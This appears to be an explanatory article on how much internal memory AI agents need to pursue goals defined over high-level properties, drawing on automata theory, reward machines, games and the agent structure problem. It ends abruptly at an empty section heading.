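# How much internal state learned AI agents need to pursue goals defined over high-level properties

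## What internal state is, and why goals might require it

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and responds with actions. Internal state, or memory in everyday terms, is the information inside the agent that changes as it acts and affects its later actions. Some agents have none and others have a lot, and it is hard to judge by intuition how much a given task requires. Researchers in robotics, automata theory, reinforcement learning (training agents by reward) and AI safety have all tried, in different forms, to find the minimum internal state an agent needs.

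For example, a robot's goal might be to stop after inspecting all six rooms of a small building. The rooms open onto a ring-shaped corridor, and the robot starts in one of them. Being in a room counts as inspecting it. At each step, the robot either moves clockwise to the next room or stops for good. Its history is everything it has observed and done so far, such as "room 4, move, room 5, move, room 6". Its policy is the rule that turns a history and a goal into an action, or into a probability for each action.

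A high-level property is a feature that many detailed states of the world share, such as "every room has been inspected" or "most of the lamps are on." For a robot inspecting six rooms, a detailed state includes which rooms it has inspected, where it is standing, and how the chairs are arranged. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of inspected and uninspected rooms, and "every room has been inspected" is true for one of them and false for the other 63. One bit can store whether the property is true, and six bits can store a checklist of the rooms, but the memory the robot needs to pursue this goal can differ from either amount.

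### Where an agent keeps what it uses

Sakcak, Weinstein and colleagues, in *Minimally sufficient structures for information-feedback policies*, describe a robot and its surroundings as two coupled machines. The external machine's state x covers the building and the robot's body, and the internal machine has a state ι. At each step, a sensor turns x into an observation y = h(x), the internal state updates to ι′ = φ(ι, y), the policy picks an action u = π(ι′), and the external state becomes f(x, u). A task is a function that labels each history 1 if it accomplishes the task and 0 otherwise. Engineers usually design the part that tracks the world first and then define a policy over its estimates. Sakcak and colleagues argue for designing the two together, since an agent that only has to act can ignore any difference in the world that never changes what it should do.

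The rules φ and π do not change while the agent runs. In a trained neural network, the parameters (or weights) are the numbers that specify those rules. They are fixed after training, so they are not internal state, however many there are.

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it has no internal state. Its action depends only on the current reading, and the 20 is a parameter. To avoid constant switching, many real thermostats use two thresholds, for example turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Between the two, the thermostat leaves the heating as it was, so it must store one bit recording whether the heating was on, unless it can sense the heater directly.

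A chess program that receives the full board can be very large and still carry no information from one move to the next. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of 270 million parameters trained to estimate the value of each legal move from a text description of the current position. Without explicitly searching through future moves, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its skill is stored entirely in its parameters, and it keeps no record of the game so far. It therefore cannot detect when the same position has occurred three times, which can end the game in a draw, and Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround. The fifty-move rule doesn't cause this problem, because the description of the position includes a move counter.

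AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, avoids the problem by taking the number of repetitions as part of its input. The current position therefore captures the full state of the game, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains. Adding the last few positions still improves play slightly, so information can help an agent without being necessary. In reconnaissance blind chess, a variant that hides the opponent's pieces, the current observation doesn't capture the full state. The agent in *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2022) works from a stack of its last 20 observations. That stack is internal state even though the network has no recurrent memory, because something has to hold the observations and drop the oldest each turn.

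A robot with a map uses both kinds of storage. If the manufacturer loads a floor plan that never changes, the plan works like a parameter, while the robot's estimate of its position on the plan is internal state. If the robot draws the map as it explores, the whole map is internal state, even if it is identical to the manufacturer's floor plan.

An agent can also use external state, which it leaves outside itself and reads back later. *Tree exploration in dual-memory model* (2021) describes an extreme case called the rotor-router, in which each junction in a network of passages holds a pointer to one of its exits. The agent leaves by that exit, and the pointer advances to the next. An agent with zero bits of its own can explore the network this way, and a junction with d exits needs only log₂ d bits, rounded up. A reader of *realizability for finite state reactive agents*, a post that models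 agents as machines with finitely many states, pointed out that the head of a Turing machine is also a finite machine and gets its power from the tape it writes on. The reader asked what stops an agent from using the world as tape. The post's model limits only what is inside the agent, and the author agreed that the world can serve as tape if the environment records the agent's actions and later shows them back.

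### Three ways to measure it

The basic measure is N, the number of distinguishable internal states, where two states count as different only if they can lead to different behaviour. In bits, this is log₂ N. A six-room checklist has 64 possible contents, or 6 bits. A count from 0 to 5 has six possible values, or about 2.6 bits. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) uses a similar count in one of its two definitions of convergence, under which a learning agent has converged when the minimal number of states needed to describe its future behaviour can no longer decrease.

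*Memory Lens* (Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin, 2016) shows how to estimate the count from outside the agent. It defines a policy's memory capacity as the smallest K such that a memory with K possible values can reproduce the policy exactly. Finding K directly would take infeasibly many samples, so the paper instead estimates the mutual information between the past and the agent's next action, given the agent's latest observation. If this is zero at every step, the policy is memoryless. Otherwise it gives a lower bound on log K, regardless of how the agent works inside.

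Dann and colleagues applied the method to agents trained on 49 Atari games. Each agent received the last four screen frames, and 10,000 games were recorded per agent. The agents' use of the earlier frames differed sharply between games. The bound can be very loose because an Atari agent chooses among at most 18 joystick commands, and one such choice can reveal at most about 4.2 bits, however much the agent has stored. The definition also treats the time step as given, so an agent that only has to count steps would be classed as needing no memory.

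Most trained networks do not have a tidy list of states. A recurrent network carries a hidden vector, a list of real numbers, from one step to the next. How much the vector can store depends on its dimension d (how many numbers it contains) and its precision (how finely the network can use each one). If each number can reliably take 2ᵇ different values, the vector has at most 2^(db) distinguishable states, or db bits. Dimension alone does not limit storage, because with unlimited precision a single number could hold a checklist for any number of rooms, with one binary digit per room.

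### What a lower bound depends on

A lower bound is an amount of state below which no agent can do the task. The amount depends on the details of the task, and the ring of six rooms is small enough to work out in full. The table gives the smallest N for a robot that follows a fixed, deterministic rule and must succeed from any starting room.

| What the robot must do | What it can observe | Smallest N | Bits |
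|---|---|---|---|
| Keep inspecting all rooms forever | Anything or nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Inspect all rooms, then stop; repeat visits allowed | Room numbers | 2 | 1 |
| Inspect all rooms, then stop; no repeat visits | Room numbers | 6 | 2.6 |
| Inspect all rooms, then stop; repeat visits allowed | No room numbers | 6 | 2.6 |
| Inspect all rooms, then stop; no repeat visits | A clock showing steps taken | 1 | 0 |

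The robot needs no memory to patrol endlessly, because it always moves on to the next room, but it does need memory to stop once it has inspected all six. Without memory, it can only use the number of the room it is in to decide whether to stop, so if it starts in a room where it would stop, it leaves the other five uninspected. One bit of memory is enough to fix this. The robot goes round until it reaches room 1, sets the bit, continues to room 6, and stops there because the bit is set.

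That method can waste up to five moves. Ruling out repeats raises N to 6, because the robot may arrive at room 3, for example, after anywhere from zero to five moves, and each case leaves a different number of moves to go. Without room numbers, the robot can avoid stopping too early only by counting, so N is 6 even if it may waste moves. A visible clock again removes the need to count. Chalk marks on the doors would too, if the robot could see the next door before deciding.

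Published bounds show the same pattern. *Label-Guided Graph Exploration with Adjustable Ratio of Labels* (2012) collects several for robots that explore unknown trees (branching networks without loops) of n nodes. A robot that must stop once it has explored everything needs at least on the order of log log log n bits of memory. One that must also return to its starting point needs at least on the order of log n bits. For a million nodes, leaving constants aside, these bounds are about 2 bits and 20 bits. Patrolling the ring requires no memory, but *Patrolling Grids with a Bit of Memory* (2023) finds that on a two-dimensional grid an agent with one bit is significantly more powerful than an agent with none.

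How much internal state an agent needs also depends on the range of situations it must handle. An agent can escape any maze without loops by following the left-hand wall, but *Patrolling Grids* cites an older theorem that no single finite automaton can escape every two-dimensional maze.

Learned agents rarely perform perfectly, so the standard required of them is usually a limit on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. Classical theory showed that an agent can act optimally by carrying a belief state, the probability it should give each hidden state of the world, but not that it has to carry one. Nayebi (2026) argues in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a belief state is also necessary, assuming low average regret across a structured family of tasks. A bound on the internal state an agent needs therefore means little unless we know what the agent can observe, how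 well it must perform, and on which tasks.

### The agent structure problem

In AI safety, interest in such bounds grew out of a wider question that Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked in 2019, which was whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. If a system reliably brings about some outcome, must it contain something like a model of the world, a goal, and a search for actions that achieve the goal? Garrabrant knew that the terms were loose and treated finding good definitions as part of the problem. The question has practical appeal because outsiders can observe an AI system's behaviour far more easily than its internal workings, and many arguments about dangerous systems assume that those systems plan.

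John Wentworth made the question more precise in 2022. He asked for a proof or refutation of the claim that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Each must be a separate part that interacts with the rest of the system through a narrow interface. Showing that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not be enough. Wentworth also ruled out settings without hidden information, as too simple to represent the everyday world.

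In 2024, Alex Altair attempted a formal version. He modelled the policy and the environment as two machines, each with its own state and each taking the other's output as input. The idea was to run every policy across a large class of environments, discard those that perform badly, and ask how much agent-like structure the remaining policies must have. Altair did not claim a theorem or even a conjecture, because "performance" and "structure" had no definitions yet.

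All three had to deal with the lookup table, a list of every possible history with the right action beside each one. The table contains no model, goal or search, yet over any finite stretch of time it can match the behaviour of any agent. If observations are single bits and the task lasts 100 steps, it has more than 10³⁰ rows. Nobody will build a table that large, but a proof that rules it out because of its size must state that assumption. Garrabrant widened the claim to include how the table was made, suggesting that perhaps only an agent-like process could fill it in. Altair proposed limiting the length of the policy's description, which excludes huge tables but still allows compressed rules that behave the same way. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* lets the environment keep growing until any finite table runs out of rows.

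Some evidence from trained networks suggests that the pure table is a limiting case. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used to test their chess network had appeared in its training data, but the network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, so it cannot have looked most of them up. The result doesn't show what the network does instead, and a network could fall anywhere between a table and a planner.

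The worry applies much less to bounds on the amount of state. The rows of a lookup table are fixed and belong with the parameters, but to pick the right row at each step, the system must carry forward either the history or some summary of it. A system that uses a table to steer the robot round the ring without repeat visits, and without a clock, must still distinguish six cases when the robot arrives at room 3, so it needs N = 6, just as a planner would.

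## Counting states with finite automata

The argument that a robot on a ring of rooms needs six states works for any agent with one correct action after every history. It turns the question of how much memory a behaviour needs into a counting problem. The count is exact for deterministic agents with finitely many possible observations.

A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states, including a starting state, and a fixed rule for choosing the next state from the current state and the input symbol. When it serves as a policy, its inputs are observations and it outputs an action at each step. Because the machine is deterministic, the observations determine its actions, so the observations alone identify a history.

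### Histories that need separate states

Suppose two histories, u and v, leave the machine in the same state. If the same observations w follow each history, the machine passes through the same states and outputs the same actions, because it keeps no other record of the past. So if the right actions during w depend on whether u or v came before, the machine must be in different states after u and after v to act correctly. Two histories are equivalent if, for every w, the right actions during w are the same after both.

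If no two of N histories are equivalent, the machine needs at least N states, or log₂ N bits, because with fewer states two of the histories would have to share one. Different continuations can separate different pairs, and a difference that appears only after a thousand further steps counts as much as one that appears immediately. The agent can't know which observations are coming, so it has to keep any information they might make relevant.

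For the robot that must not repeat a visit, the six cases at room 3 are histories of this kind. For example, the robot should stop in room 4 if it has already inspected four other rooms, but move on from room 4 if it has inspected only two. Every other pair of cases likewise calls for different actions later on.

The argument holds regardless of how the machine works internally. But in a network with real-valued states, two states can differ only very slightly, which complicates counting them.

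John Myhill and Anil Nerode developed this way of counting at the University of Chicago in 1957, and Nerode published on it in *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). In 1959, Rabin and Scott extended the work to machines they treated as "black boxes" with finitely many internal states. Their machines read a whole string and then answer yes or no. An agent has to act at every step, so applying the theorem to agents requires a version for machines that produce a string of outputs.

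### A machine that attains the bound

Let f(u) be the string of actions that the agent outputs over the history u. Buls (2022), in *The Lamplighter Group*, gives the definition that the agent version needs. The remainder of f after u, written f_u, is the function that satisfies

f(uw) = f(u) f_u(w)

for every continuation w. In words, f_u(w) is the part of the output that the agent produces during w, once u has already happened. Histories u and v are equivalent exactly when f_u and f_v are the same function. The definition has to leave out the actions before w. Otherwise two histories of different lengths would never be equivalent, because their output strings would have different lengths, and every agent would appear to need infinitely many states.

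The smallest machine has one state for each class of equivalent histories, where [u] denotes the class that contains the history u. The machine starts in the class of the empty history. When it is in [u] and observes o, it outputs f_u(o) and moves to [uo].

These rules must give the same result whichever history u is chosen from the class. If u and v are equivalent, the agent acts identically after both, whatever observations follow. It therefore gives the same action on o in both cases, and it acts identically after uo and vo, so they are equivalent too. The machine thus outputs the right action on each observation and moves to the right class for the next one. By induction, it reproduces f over histories of any length.

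The machine has as many states as there are classes, and no machine with the same behaviour can have fewer. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) adds that this smallest machine is unique apart from the names of its states. It also describes how to reduce any machine with the right behaviour to the smallest one, by discarding states that no input can reach and then merging states that give the same outputs as each other for every future input. Two agents with identical behaviour therefore reduce to the same machine, however different their original designs were.

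The number of states an agent needs depends on whether it is modeled as a Mealy machine or a Moore machine. A Mealy machine chooses its action from its state and the current observation, while a Moore machine chooses it from its state alone, after the observation has updated that state. A simple thermostat with one threshold needs only one state as a Mealy machine, because it acts on the current temperature. As a Moore machine it needs two, one for "heat" and one for "don't heat". Converting a Mealy machine to a Moore machine multiplies the number of states by at most the number of actions, so with two actions it adds at most one bit. The six-room counts and, unless otherwise noted, the counts below use the Mealy convention, which measures only what the agent carries from one observation to the next.

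### Which behaviours a finite agent can produce

In 2026, Vardhan, a participant in the Dovetail Research Fellowship, applied this theory to AI agents in *realizability for finite state reactive agents*. A finite-state reactive agent is a Mealy machine read as a policy. Vardhan's theorem is that some such agent can implement a deterministic behaviour f exactly when three conditions hold:

- f produces one action for each observation;
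- f(u) is always the beginning of f(uw), so later observations never change past actions;
- the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes.

Any finite machine meets the first two conditions because of how it operates, and it meets the third because it can't have more classes than states. Conversely, the construction above turns any behaviour that meets all three conditions into a finite machine.

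The second condition rules out behaviours that no amount of memory would make possible. Vardhan describes an agent whose first action depends on whether the total number of observations will be odd or even, information that doesn't exist yet when the first observation arrives. Only the third condition is about memory.

The mathematics predates its use for agents. Buls lists the same criterion among standard results, and *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* credits it to Eilenberg. Vardhan describes the finite-memory condition as the counterpart of the Myhill–Nerode theorem for functions between strings. The application to agents contributes the interpretation of the symbols as observations and actions, and works out what that implies for policies.

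**Avoiding two ones in a row.** An agent receives a stream of bits and, after each bit, should output 1 if the stream so far has never contained "11", and 0 otherwise. To do this, it only needs to remember whether "11" has occurred and, if it hasn't, whether the last bit was a 1. This sorts the possible histories into three classes, and the smallest machine has one state for each.

| State | History so far | If the next bit is 0 | If the next bit is 1 |
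|---|---|---|---|
| A | No "11"; empty or ends in 0 | Output 1, stay in A | Output 1, go to B |
| B | No "11"; ends in 1 | Output 1, go to A | Output 0, go to C |
| C | Contains "11" | Output 0, stay in C | Output 0, stay in C |

The machine outputs 111 on the input 101 and 10 on the input 11. All three states are necessary because any two of them give different outputs for some next input. A 1 produces an output of 1 from state A and 0 from state B, while a 0 produces a different output from C than from A or B. Storing the state therefore takes log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, however long the stream runs.

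**Signalling every k steps.** The observations carry no information, and the agent should output 1 on every k-th step and 0 on the rest. Two histories are equivalent exactly when their lengths leave the same remainder after division by k. If the remainders differ, the next signals are due at different times, so the correct outputs differ when the earlier one is due. The agent therefore needs k states. Signalling every thousand steps takes a thousand states, or about 10 bits of memory.

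**Detecting perfect squares.** After each bit, the agent should output 1 if the number of ones so far is a perfect square (0, 1, 4, 9 and so on). No finite number of states is enough. If one history has i ones and another has i + d, where d is positive, there is an r large enough that r² > i and 2r + 1 > d. After r² − i more ones, the first count is r², a square, and the second is r² + d, which lies strictly between r² and the next square, r² + 2r + 1. The agent must then give different outputs, so histories with different numbers of ones are never equivalent, and there are infinitely many equivalence classes.

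The theorem rules out a finite agent that is correct forever, but the memory needed for a long but limited run grows only with the logarithm of the count. A counter needs about 20 bits to handle any stream with fewer than a million ones. A 64-bit counter that received a million ones every second would run for more than 500,000 years before it overflowed.

It is easy to count too many states when designing a machine by hand, and Vardhan does so in two other examples. In an early version of the post, an agent reads a binary number one digit at a time and outputs the remainder of the number so far when divided by k. If the current remainder is r and the next digit is b, the new remainder is that of 2r + b. For k = 3, the input 101 produces the outputs 1, 2, 2. The post gives k classes for every k, one per remainder, which is correct for odd k, but half as many are enough for even k. With k =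 4, remainders of 0 and 2 both lead to 0 if the next digit is 0 and to 1 if it is 1, so the agent never has to tell them apart. With k = 2, the remainder is the latest digit, so the agent needs no memory.

The other case is an agent that signals when the number of occurrences of some letter has a given remainder after division by m and the stream ends in a given letter. The post's hand-built machine stores both the remainder and the last letter. It doesn't need to store the last letter, because the agent observes that letter when it has to act, so m states suffice. With an alphabet of four letters and m = 5, the hand-built machine has 25 states (five remainders times five last-letter values, including "no letter yet"), and merging reduces them to 5. A working machine gives only an upper bound on the number of states required, and establishing a lower bound requires a set of mutually inequivalent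 histories.

The remainder example also shows that an agent can track a property of a large object with very little state. The number it reads could have a billion digits, far more than the agent can store, but three states are enough to track the number's remainder after division by 3.

### One behaviour and many

These counts all apply to a fixed behaviour, with one correct action for each history. Goals usually allow more than one behaviour. An agent told to signal exactly every k steps needs k states, but an agent told only to signal at least once every k steps can signal at every step, which takes one state. The number of states a goal requires is the smallest number needed by any behaviour that achieves it, so a lower bound for one successful policy need not hold for the goal.

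Vardhan represents a goal of this kind as a specification, which lists the acceptable action strings for each history of observations. One of the post's specifications accepts any string of n actions in which exactly half are ones, rounding down if n is odd. For n = 10 there are 252 such strings. If the agent is judged only after ten steps, it can output 0000011111, which takes six states because it has to count the zeros. It can also output 0101010101, which takes two states because it only has to alternate.

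Checking the agent after every step rules out all but one of the 252 options. The first action must be 0, since half of one rounds down to zero. The second must be 1, the third 0, and so on. Alternation is the only acceptable behaviour, so its two-state bound also applies to the goal.

The post also discusses whether a set of machines can satisfy a specification between them, with a different machine allowed for each history. This is much weaker than requiring one agent to succeed throughout. Suppose that after n observations the only acceptable output is n − 1 zeros followed by a 1. For any given n, a machine with n states can count to n and output the 1 at the right time, but no single agent can satisfy the specification for every n. Vardhan attributes this to a need for infinite memory, but more memory wouldn't help, because the specification already fails the condition on past actions.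 The agent must have output 1 after one step and 01 after two, so it would have to go back and change its first action from 1 to 0.

The theorem leaves out agents that act at random, and it doesn't count marks that an agent leaves in its environment.

### What robust performance implies about structure

The Myhill–Nerode argument starts from a fully known behaviour, whereas the agent structure problem assumes only that a policy performs well across many situations. In *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured*, Winter Cross, another Dovetail researcher, derives a fact about a policy's internal structure from its performance alone. Cross's framework builds on Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which uses "policy" for anything that might turn out to be an agent.

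Cross begins with a sequence of environments E₁, E₂, E₃, …, each containing the one before. Each environment has a finite set of states and a probability of moving from one state to another under each action. No action leads from a state in a smaller environment to a state that a larger one adds. Each environment also has a finite set of goals, which includes the goals of the smaller environments. A goal can be any condition on what happens, as long as each policy has a definite probability of achieving it from each starting state.

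A goal and a starting state together form an initial condition. The performance of a policy π in the n-th environment is the sum of its success probabilities over all initial conditions there:

P_n(π) = Σ Pr(π succeeds from c), summed over all initial conditions c in E_n.

This sum never falls as n increases, and Cross defines robustness as the rate at which it grows. At worst, performance stops rising. At best, when the policy always succeeds, it grows as fast as the number of initial conditions.

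The growing environments are meant to exclude lookup tables, which can do well in any single finite environment but have no row for some inputs once the environment is large enough. Cross has the policy take one default action for all such inputs.

The bound on tables follows in a few lines. Suppose the rows of a table mention m different initial conditions. On those, the policy can succeed at most m times in total. From every other initial condition, the policy never finds its situation in the table, so it takes the default action d at every step and does exactly as well as the constant policy that always chooses d. Hence

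P_n(table) ≤ m + P_n(always d).

Since m doesn't grow with n, a table can't be more robust than its default action. The last step counts all constant levels of performance, including zero, as equally poor. Without that convention, a table with a single success would count as more robust than constant policies that always fail.

The bound implies that a policy more robust than every constant policy can't be a lookup table. So there must be at least two actions that the policy takes on infinitely many inputs each. If there were only one, the inputs that lead to other actions would form a finite list, and the policy would be a lookup table.

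Cross then assumes that a finite automaton implements the policy. At each decision, this Moore-style machine reads a string that encodes the goal, the starting state and the history so far, and the label on the state it ends in is the action. If infinitely many strings lead to some action, one of them must be longer than the number of states, so the automaton must visit some state twice while reading it. The path between the two visits is a loop. Cross argues that the two actions belong to different states, and concludes that the automaton must contain at least two distinct loops, one for each action.

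That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose an automaton has two states, A and B, and switches state on every symbol. Its action is "turn the lamp on" in A and "turn the lamp off" in B. Starting from A, it responds to strings of even length with "on" and to strings of odd length with "off", so each action has infinitely many inputs. Yet both actions lie on the automaton's only loop, which runs from A to B and back. The post's pictures of permitted structures include an automaton with "a loop that is not a self-loop", which appears to be a machine of this kind.

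The counterexample also has to be robust, and a small setting makes it so. Cross notes that the proof still works for a single environment with an ever-growing list of goals. For example, the environment could be a lamp that starts either on or off. Goal m is for the lamp to alternate between on and off for the first m steps, starting with on. If the goal and starting state are encoded in an even number of symbols, and each step adds one symbol, the automaton alternates correctly. With n goals and two starting states, it succeeds from all 2n initial conditions. A policy that always turns the lamp on achieves only goal 1, so its performance never exceeds 2, and a policy that always turns it off achieves no goals.

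A corrected version of the result is that a robust policy's automaton must have at least two states with different actions, each of which lies on a loop or can be reached from one, possibly the same one. Having a loop isn't enough to separate robust policies from lookup tables, because every finite automaton that accepts input of unlimited length has one, even the automaton of a constant policy. In a lookup table's automaton, every state on or after a loop gives the default action, whereas in a robust policy's automaton the action can still vary after the machine has gone round a loop. This means that the robust policy responds to some pattern shared by infinitely many inputs. Cross reports that a similar result holds for pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack in addition to finitely many states.

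The theorem gives no useful minimum number of states. Two actions need two labels, so an automaton in this model always needs at least two states, and the lamp example shows that two can be enough for the highest possible robustness. Having more states also doesn't indicate more structure. Suppose a lookup table copies the alternating automaton for every input shorter than 100 symbols and then always turns the lamp on. Its smallest automaton has 101 states, because it has to count how far it is from the end of the table. This automaton is far larger than the two-state machine but far less robust.

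The states in Cross's model are only sometimes run-time memory, because the automaton receives the whole history at every decision and something else may be storing that history. If each step only adds symbols to the end of the string, as in the lamp example, the automaton can keep its state and read just the new symbols, so its states count as internal state in the usual sense. If the encoding changes the whole string at each step, the automaton has to start again from the beginning, and the number of its states is a poor measure of how much the complete system carries forward.

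Altair wrote that finding a policy with robustly high performance and no agent-like structure would be as exciting as proving that none exists. The alternating machine fits that description, but only because the lamp is so easy to control. Cross describes the loops as far from anything that would make a policy an agent, and suggests adding assumptions about the environment that might force a policy to contain something like a world model or a search process.

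## Goals that unfold over time

An agent that can see everything relevant about the present, such as which room it is in and which lamps are on, may still need memory. A goal like "fetch the coffee, then take it to the office" depends on what has already happened, and the present may show no trace of that. Since no relevant facts about the present are hidden from this agent, any need for memory comes from its goal.

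### Pairing the goal with the world

The standard way to handle such a goal is the product construction. It begins by translating the goal into a finite automaton that tracks progress. A labelling function L picks out the facts that matter to the goal, and whenever the world enters a new state s′, the automaton moves from its current state q to

q′ = δ(q, L(s′)),

where δ is a fixed update rule. Some of the automaton's states count as success. The agent chooses its action from the pair (s, q), as though the pair were the state of a larger world. In that larger world, the goal is simply to reach any pair in which q is a success state. This takes no further memory, because the agent can always pick an action that brings it closer. Since the agent can see s, it only has to store q, so a goal whose automaton has |Q| states costs at most log₂ |Q| bits.

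*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this construction in reinforcement learning. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads high-level events and whose current state determines the agent's reward function. In the paper's office example, an agent moves around a grid that contains coffee, an office and breakable decorations. The machine stays in state u₀ until the agent reaches the coffee, and then moves to u₁. Entering the office while the machine is in u₁ ends the task with a reward of 1, while stepping on a decoration ends it with no reward.

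Entering the office earns a reward only after the agent has picked up the coffee, so it takes both location and machine state to determine the reward. Any policy that acts on both earns the same expected return in the original task as in the product. The agent needs one bit to tell u₀ from u₁.

That bit lets the agent take the shortest route from any starting point, but an agent can sometimes deliver the coffee without it. If the floor plan has a loop that passes the coffee and the office, avoids the decorations and never crosses itself, an agent can join the loop and follow it without storing anything. It may pass the office before picking up the coffee, but it will deliver the coffee on a later pass.

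A person normally has to write the automaton, but DeepSynth, a method that Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues describe in *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, infers one from the events an agent records while exploring. A solver starts with a one-state automaton and adds states until it finds one that fits the records. A single state that permits everything would fit any records, so the method also rejects automata that allow short sequences of events the agent never recorded. The learning agent then chooses actions based on both the world state and the automaton's state. Hasanbeig and colleagues report that this cut the number of training iterations by two orders of magnitude compared with deep reinforcement learning alone, in tests that included the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent must get through a series of unrewarded steps before it can score by collecting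 a key.

### What different goals cost

The table compares goals for an imaginary robot that people carry from room to room in any order. The robot sees the number of each room it enters, and must then announce whether some condition on its visits so far is true. For each condition, the table gives the smallest number of states the robot needs to always answer correctly.

| What the robot must announce | Smallest number of states | For k = 10 |
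|---|---|---|
| Whether it has ever visited room 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Whether it has visited k rooms in a given order | k + 1 | 11 |
| Whether it has visited all k rooms, in any order | 2ᵏ | 1,024 |
| Whether it has visited room 1 an odd number of times | 2 | 2 |
| Whether it has visited rooms 1 and 2 equally often | No finite number | No finite number |

The robot only needs to store how far it has got through the list when the order matters, but it needs a full checklist when any order will do. The Myhill–Nerode argument shows that nothing smaller will work. If two checklists differ, one has a tick beside some room that the other lacks. If the carriers then take the robot through all the other rooms, the right answer is "yes" for the checklist with the tick and "no" for the one without it. Every checklist therefore needs its own state, so ten rooms take 1,024 states, or 10 bits. A robot that stops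 as soon as it can say "yes" saves one state, because it never has to store the completed checklist.

An agent needs only one bit to track whether a count is odd, however large the count grows, but it needs unlimited memory to compare two counts that can grow without limit. This also limits reward machines, which, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached a state unless that count is capped.

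### Checking a goal and achieving it

Now suppose the robot chooses its own route. The ten rooms are in a row along a corridor, and the robot can start in any of them and moves one room at a time. It stores one bit, its direction of travel, which is initially "left". It goes left until it reaches room 1, switches the bit to "right", and then goes right. When it reaches room 10 with the bit set to "right", it has visited every room, so it can announce this and stop. The same two states are enough for a corridor with a thousand rooms.

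A robot with a fixed rule and no memory can't do this from every starting point. If it starts in room 5, it has to leave in one direction to reach the first end and later pass through room 5 in the other direction. It sees the same room number both times, so only memory can make it act differently.

Part of the saving comes from the corridor's layout. Even if people carry the robot, as long as they move it one room at a time, it has visited every room once it has visited both end rooms. Tracking visits to the two end rooms takes four states, instead of the 1,024 needed to track all ten rooms separately. If the robot chooses its own route, it needs only two states, because it can visit room 1 before it heads for room 10.

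Checking whether a goal has been achieved can take far more memory than achieving it, because a checker has to be right about every sequence of events that might occur, while an agent only has to handle the sequences its own policy allows. The automaton that checks a goal therefore gives an upper bound on the memory needed to achieve it, which can be very loose.

The same gap appears in games against an opponent. *How to Play Optimally for Regular Objectives?* (Bouyer, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which one player tries to produce a sequence of events that a finite automaton recognises and the other tries to prevent it. Either player can always play optimally by storing the automaton's state, but for some goals a smaller memory is enough in every game. Checking whether a particular memory design is enough takes polynomial time. Deciding whether there is a design of a given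 size that is enough is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

### When an opponent can interfere

For some goals but not all, an opponent can force the agent to keep a nearly complete checklist. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) analyses games in which two players move a token around a graph. The agent has to visit k targets in any order while its opponent tries to stop it. Both players can see where the token is.

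If each of k targets is a single place, such as a room, k memory states are enough. If the agent can't force its way from room A to room B or from B to A, the opponent wins by waiting until the agent reaches one of them and then blocking the other. So whenever the agent can win, it can force its way between any two rooms in at least one direction, and there is an order in which it can visit all of them whatever the opponent does. The agent stores only which room comes next. For ten rooms, it needs at most 10 states, compared with 1,024 for the robot that must announce whether it has visited rooms in an order set by others.

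The number of states needed rises sharply when several places can satisfy the same target. Bose and colleagues prove that 2ᵏ − 1 states are always enough for an agent with k targets and that some games require that many, a bound that also appears in *The surprizing complexity of generalized reachability games* (2010). Their example is a graph shaped like a flower with k petals. Each round starts at the centre, where the opponent picks a petal. In petal i, the agent can either visit target i and return to the centre, or visit every target except i and end the game. Ending the game wins only if the agent has already visited target i. The agent can therefore win by returning to the centre the first time the opponent picks a given petal and ending the game the second time, but it must remember which petals it has visited.

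To see why it can't get by with less, list for each memory state the petals in which the agent would end the game. If the agent has fewer than 2ᵏ − 1 states, there is some set X, missing at least one petal, that matches none of these lists. The opponent always picks a petal on which X and the agent's current list disagree:

- If the petal is in X but not on the list, the agent visits its target and returns to the centre. If this goes on forever, the agent never visits a target outside X.
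- If the petal is on the list but not in X, the agent ends the game. It has only visited targets in X up to then, so it misses this petal's target.

With ten targets (k = 10), the agent needs 1,023 states in the flower game. The number of states can still grow exponentially when each target has at most two places, and Bose and colleagues give games of this kind that require 63 states for ten targets. The opponent also needs memory in some games, but never more than 252 states for ten targets. It can reuse plans, since a plan that wins after the agent has visited a set of targets also wins if the agent has visited only some of them.

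### Goals written in temporal logic

Engineers often write goals in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". A short formula can require an enormous automaton. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, as 2 raised to a power that itself grows exponentially.

For example, suppose an agent reads a stream of binary codes, each n digits long and preceded by a marker. The stream ends with a question mark and one last code, and the goal is satisfied if that code appeared earlier. The formula for this goal requires that eventually there is a marker after which each of the n digits matches the corresponding digit after the question mark. Reaching the i-th digit takes i uses of "next", so the length of the formula grows roughly as n².

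An automaton that checks this goal has to store which codes have appeared, because the last code could be any of them. There are 2ⁿ possible codes and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes. With five-digit codes, that is 32 codes and more than four billion sets. The memory needed grows only singly exponentially, because a set can be stored with one bit per code. Five-digit codes need 32 bits, which would fit in any computer's memory, but 40-digit codes need more than a trillion bits.

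An agent needs this much internal state to tell whether the last code in a stream appeared earlier, if someone else chooses the codes. If the agent writes the stream itself, it can repeat one code throughout and only has to track its position.

### Goals with no finishing point

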